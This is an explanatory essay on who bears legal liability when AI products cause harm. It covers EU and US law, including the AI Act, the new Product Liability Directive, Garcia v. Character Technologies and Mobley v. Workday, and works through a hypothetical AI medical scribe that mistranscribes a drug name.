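Companies usually divide the risk among themselves before anyone is hurt. According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers of AI services typically give smaller customers standard terms that deny liability for what happens through the service and let the supplier change or withdraw it. Usage policies add conditions, such as the one in OpenAI's October 2025 policies, which barred tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A company that sells an AI scribe can meet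 such a condition by telling clinics that a doctor must review every note, and the clinics then tell their doctors. Each step is reasonable, but together they leave the checking to the doctors, who have the least time for it.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses of its AI agent. A contract between companies may also cap a supplier's liability. Suppose a scribe company pays a developer €40,000 a year under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the model's mistake costs the scribe company €600,000, the company can recover at most €40,000 from the developer.

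A patient who never signed the contract is generally not bound by it. Courts may also decline to rely on the labels companies choose in their contracts. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly given more weight to which party actually controls the processing of personal data than to what the contract calls it.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates developers, product makers and deployers, but gives an injured person no right to compensation. Its rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, took effect in August 2025. Among other things, developers must keep technical documentation and tell the companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations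 pose this risk. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

A code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company that follows the code must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and information. This is close to Thompson's proposal, but it applies inside one company and only to systemic risk.

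A product maker that modifies a model can become the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original, and limit the new provider's duties to the modification. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite. Nearly every scribe company will therefore fall far below the threshold, even if its changes make the model much worse at understanding one accent.

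Product makers have other duties if their application counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including many in hiring, policing, asylum and access to public services. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III uses now begin on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments extend the legal basis for using certain personal data to detect bias, which could help a company test its product on different communities.

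Under the final EU AI Act, a company that repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, which partly addresses Cobbe and colleagues' objection. But an original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use is exempt from this duty, and a sentence in its terms may be enough to do that. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not count as high-risk.

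### Defective products in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), provides compensation without requiring a claimant to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules, whose application to software is disputed, still govern older products. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

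The EU's product liability directive now treats software as a product, whether it is installed or used online. The company that makes the product is liable, and so is a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. A hospital that builds a scribe for its own use, as Alberta's health service did, would also count as a manufacturer in the EU. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's maker is liable too. The directive doesn't mention foundation models, but it defines a component broadly enough that a model inside a scribe should qualify. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

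Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. If a scribe company builds on a model that a university gives away, the patient can claim from the company but not from the university. This protects open research and gives product makers a strong reason to test free models.

Several provisions bear directly on the gaps between test and use:

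- A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the cause was a software update, or the lack of a necessary one, within its control. A supplier that changed a chatbot as Tessa's did could not rely on the safety of the earlier version.
- A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. Its own ignorance is not enough.
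- A warning does not make a defective product safe, so "always check the note" is not a complete answer.
- A doctor's failure to catch an error does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.
- A contract cannot limit the patient's rights under the directive.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

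The main limit is that the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. According to its introductory notes, financial loss alone, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability. A patient injured by a wrong dose can therefore claim compensation, but a person who loses an asylum case because of a bad summary cannot. A false statement in a medical file is not enough by itself either, because clinics use those files professionally.

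The new directive's recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column contained advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A scribe company might argue that an incorrect note is also only information. The better view is that the software that wrote the note is the defective product, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

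### American courts and laws

The United States has no national law of this kind, and product liability is mostly state law. The most important ruling on a foundation model inside another company's product came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its model into the app.

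The court ruled only on whether the claims could proceed, so it did not establish that either company had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it shows that a developer cannot assume a case against it will end because the product carries another company's name.

In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said employers that used Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Discrimination law mainly applies to employers, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as their agent by doing part of the hiring for them. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over as a group. Workday denies discrimination. If the agency argument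 succeeds, a product maker could be directly liable when its customers hand it a decision they used to make themselves. The argument fits software that rejects applicants better than software that drafts a note for a doctor to approve.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law addresses blaming the computer, one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, but does little about the problem of "many hands", where responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed to the harm.

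According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule would more easily fit an AI agent that breaks into a company's network than an AI scribe that transcribes a drug name incorrectly.

State frontier-model laws deal mainly with catastrophes. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also concern severe risks from the most powerful models. An AI medical scribe that injured 60 people one at a time in 40 hospitals would probably not qualify. Those patients would have to rely on negligence, product liability and malpractice law.

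### What a passed evaluation does in court

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Passing a relevant test is good evidence that it did, but not conclusive evidence. American courts have held since The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, that a whole industry can be careless. A company can therefore lose even if it ran the same benchmark as its competitors.

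A test can also hurt the company that ran it, because it may prove that the company knew of the danger. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the formula of the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a scribe company's test finds a wrong drug in 0.4% of notes, and doctors write a million notes a year with the product. That makes 4,000 errors. If doctors catch 95% of them, 200 remain, and if one in 100 of those causes a serious injury costing $500,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A screen that makes the doctor confirm each drug costs $200,000. On these invented figures, the company should have added it, and its own test supplies the evidence.

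| What the company did | Negligence claim | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a relevant test and found no problem | Good evidence of care | No excuse if the product was defective, but may help show that it was safe enough |
| Ran a test on something else, such as exam questions | Weak evidence of care | Little value |
| Found the problem and released the product | Strong evidence that it knew | Helps prove the defect and defeats the claim that nobody could have discovered it |
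| Ran no test | Depends on whether a careful company would have | No excuse, but the claimant has less evidence to obtain |

The last row is a problem because a company can't disclose a test it never ran, so lawyers may advise against testing. An employee of one developer has described this kind of wilful ignorance. The EU's presumption for technically complex cases reduces the advantage of not testing, and mandatory testing would reduce it more. A breach of mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the injury creates a presumption that the product was defective. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties therefore also delays injured people's ability to use those duties in court.

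American and EU courts treat a company's actions after an injury differently. American federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. In the EU, a court deciding whether a product is defective must take a recall into account.

### A wrong drug in the notes

Suppose a patient with a strong accent tells her doctor that she takes hydralazine for high blood pressure. The clinic's AI scribe writes hydroxyzine, a drug for itching and anxiety, and the doctor signs the note. A month later, a colleague renews the patient's prescription from that note. She stops getting her blood pressure medicine and has a stroke three weeks later.

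The developer had tested its speech model on general English and published the word error rate, with a warning that accuracy was lower for some accents. The scribe company had tested its product on 1,000 notes, found a wrong drug in four, and told the clinic that 99.6% were free of such errors. It did not mention that three of the four came from the 50 speakers with this patient's accent. The error rate was 6% for those speakers and about 0.1% for everyone else. If every note had a 0.4% chance of error regardless of accent, three or more errors among those 50 would occur in only about one in 900 tests. The clinic did not test the product itself.

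Under the EU directive, the stroke is a personal injury, so the patient can claim from the scribe company as manufacturer. The signed note and her old prescription should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure of the test. The breakdown by accent would be strong evidence of a defect. The company's warning that doctors must review each note would not protect it, since a busy doctor can easily confuse two similar names. The company could argue that her blood pressure might have caused the stroke anyway, but once she has proved the defect, the court would probably presume that it caused the stroke, because a stroke is a typical result of untreated high blood pressure. The company would then have to prove otherwise.

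The developer's liability is less certain. The patient would have to show that the speech model was defective and that this made the scribe defective. The developer could blame the scribe's design, because the scribe company knew about the accents and added no check on drug names. The developer's published warning supports this defence by showing what the scribe company should have known. The clinic did not make the scribe, so any claim against it would depend on national rules about negligent care. If both companies are liable for €600,000 in damages, the patient can collect the full amount from either. The scribe company could then seek a contribution from the developer, but a €40,000 liability cap in their contract might leave it paying most of the damages.

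In California, she would probably start with the clinic and its doctors, whom she could sue for malpractice because they signed and relied on a wrong note. A negligence claim against the scribe company also looks strong, because the company had found the errors and left out the accent figures when it spoke to the clinic. If she could show that the company consciously disregarded patients' safety, she might also ask for punitive damages, which require much stronger proof.

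She could also claim that the scribe was a defective product, but would first have to persuade the court that such software is a product. If she did, and showed that the scribe's design caused the injury, California law could require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would be difficult because a cheap confirmation screen was available. The company would probably blame the doctors. In a California negligence case, the court can make each defendant at fault pay all of her economic losses, such as hospital bills, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

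Her claim against the developer would resemble Garcia's against Google. American courts generally hold a component supplier liable if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. A developer that sold the same model to everyone and never worked on the scribe has a good defence on the second ground. AB 316 would stop all of them from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

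Evaluation therefore affects each party's responsibility differently. The developer's general test modestly supports the developer's case, mainly because it came with a warning. The scribe company's test counts heavily against the company, despite the excellent overall score. The clinic's reliance on the 99.6% figure may seem reasonable, but a court could ask why the clinic never requested results for patients like its own.

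### Harm spread thinly over a community

This patient has a serious injury and a note that shows the mistake. Most people with her accent would have smaller losses, such as an extra appointment, a delayed referral or an hour spent correcting a record. If 100,000 people each lose €60, the total is €6 million, but none of them will spend €5,000 on a lawyer to recover €60.

Causation is also hard to prove, even for serious injuries. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people in a community would be seriously injured by medication errors each year anyway, and that a faulty scribe raises this to 18. The scribe causes eight of the 18 injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 44%. Where a claimant must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, all 18 people could lose if they had only these statistics. Recordings of individual conversations might show which injuries the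 scribe caused, but clinics often delete them.

A group action spreads the cost of suing, but works best when everyone suffered in the same way. Here, one patient's doctor caught the error, another's did not, and a third patient would have missed the appointment regardless. American federal courts also require each person awarded damages to have suffered a concrete harm. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the error. By the same reasoning, a patient may have no claim for damages over an unread false sentence in a medical file until somebody acts on it.

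Discrimination law suits communities better in one respect, because a difference in outcomes between groups can itself be evidence. This is why the Workday case could go forward for a whole age group. But a claim requires a protected characteristic and data on the group, and a dialect or speech disorder doesn't always clearly count as a protected characteristic. EU data protection law gives people the right to have false personal data corrected and to claim compensation for non-material harm, however minor, if they can prove they suffered it.

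The Product Liability Directive helps somewhat. Organisations can bring claims on behalf of several injured people where EU or national law allows it. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, so if every clinic runs the same version of an AI scribe, the first successful claim could make the next easier. The three-year limit for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim usually expires after ten years, which could be too soon for someone who finds an old error in a file.

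The directive still does not cover discrimination or financial loss. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in these cases, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

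Compensation would also be only part of a remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes paying for a harm from repairing the system and preventing the next failure. Paying damages to one patient would not oblige a developer to repair its speech model. A regulator could order that repair before any patient was injured badly enough to sue, but it would first need to know that the scattered errors had a common cause.
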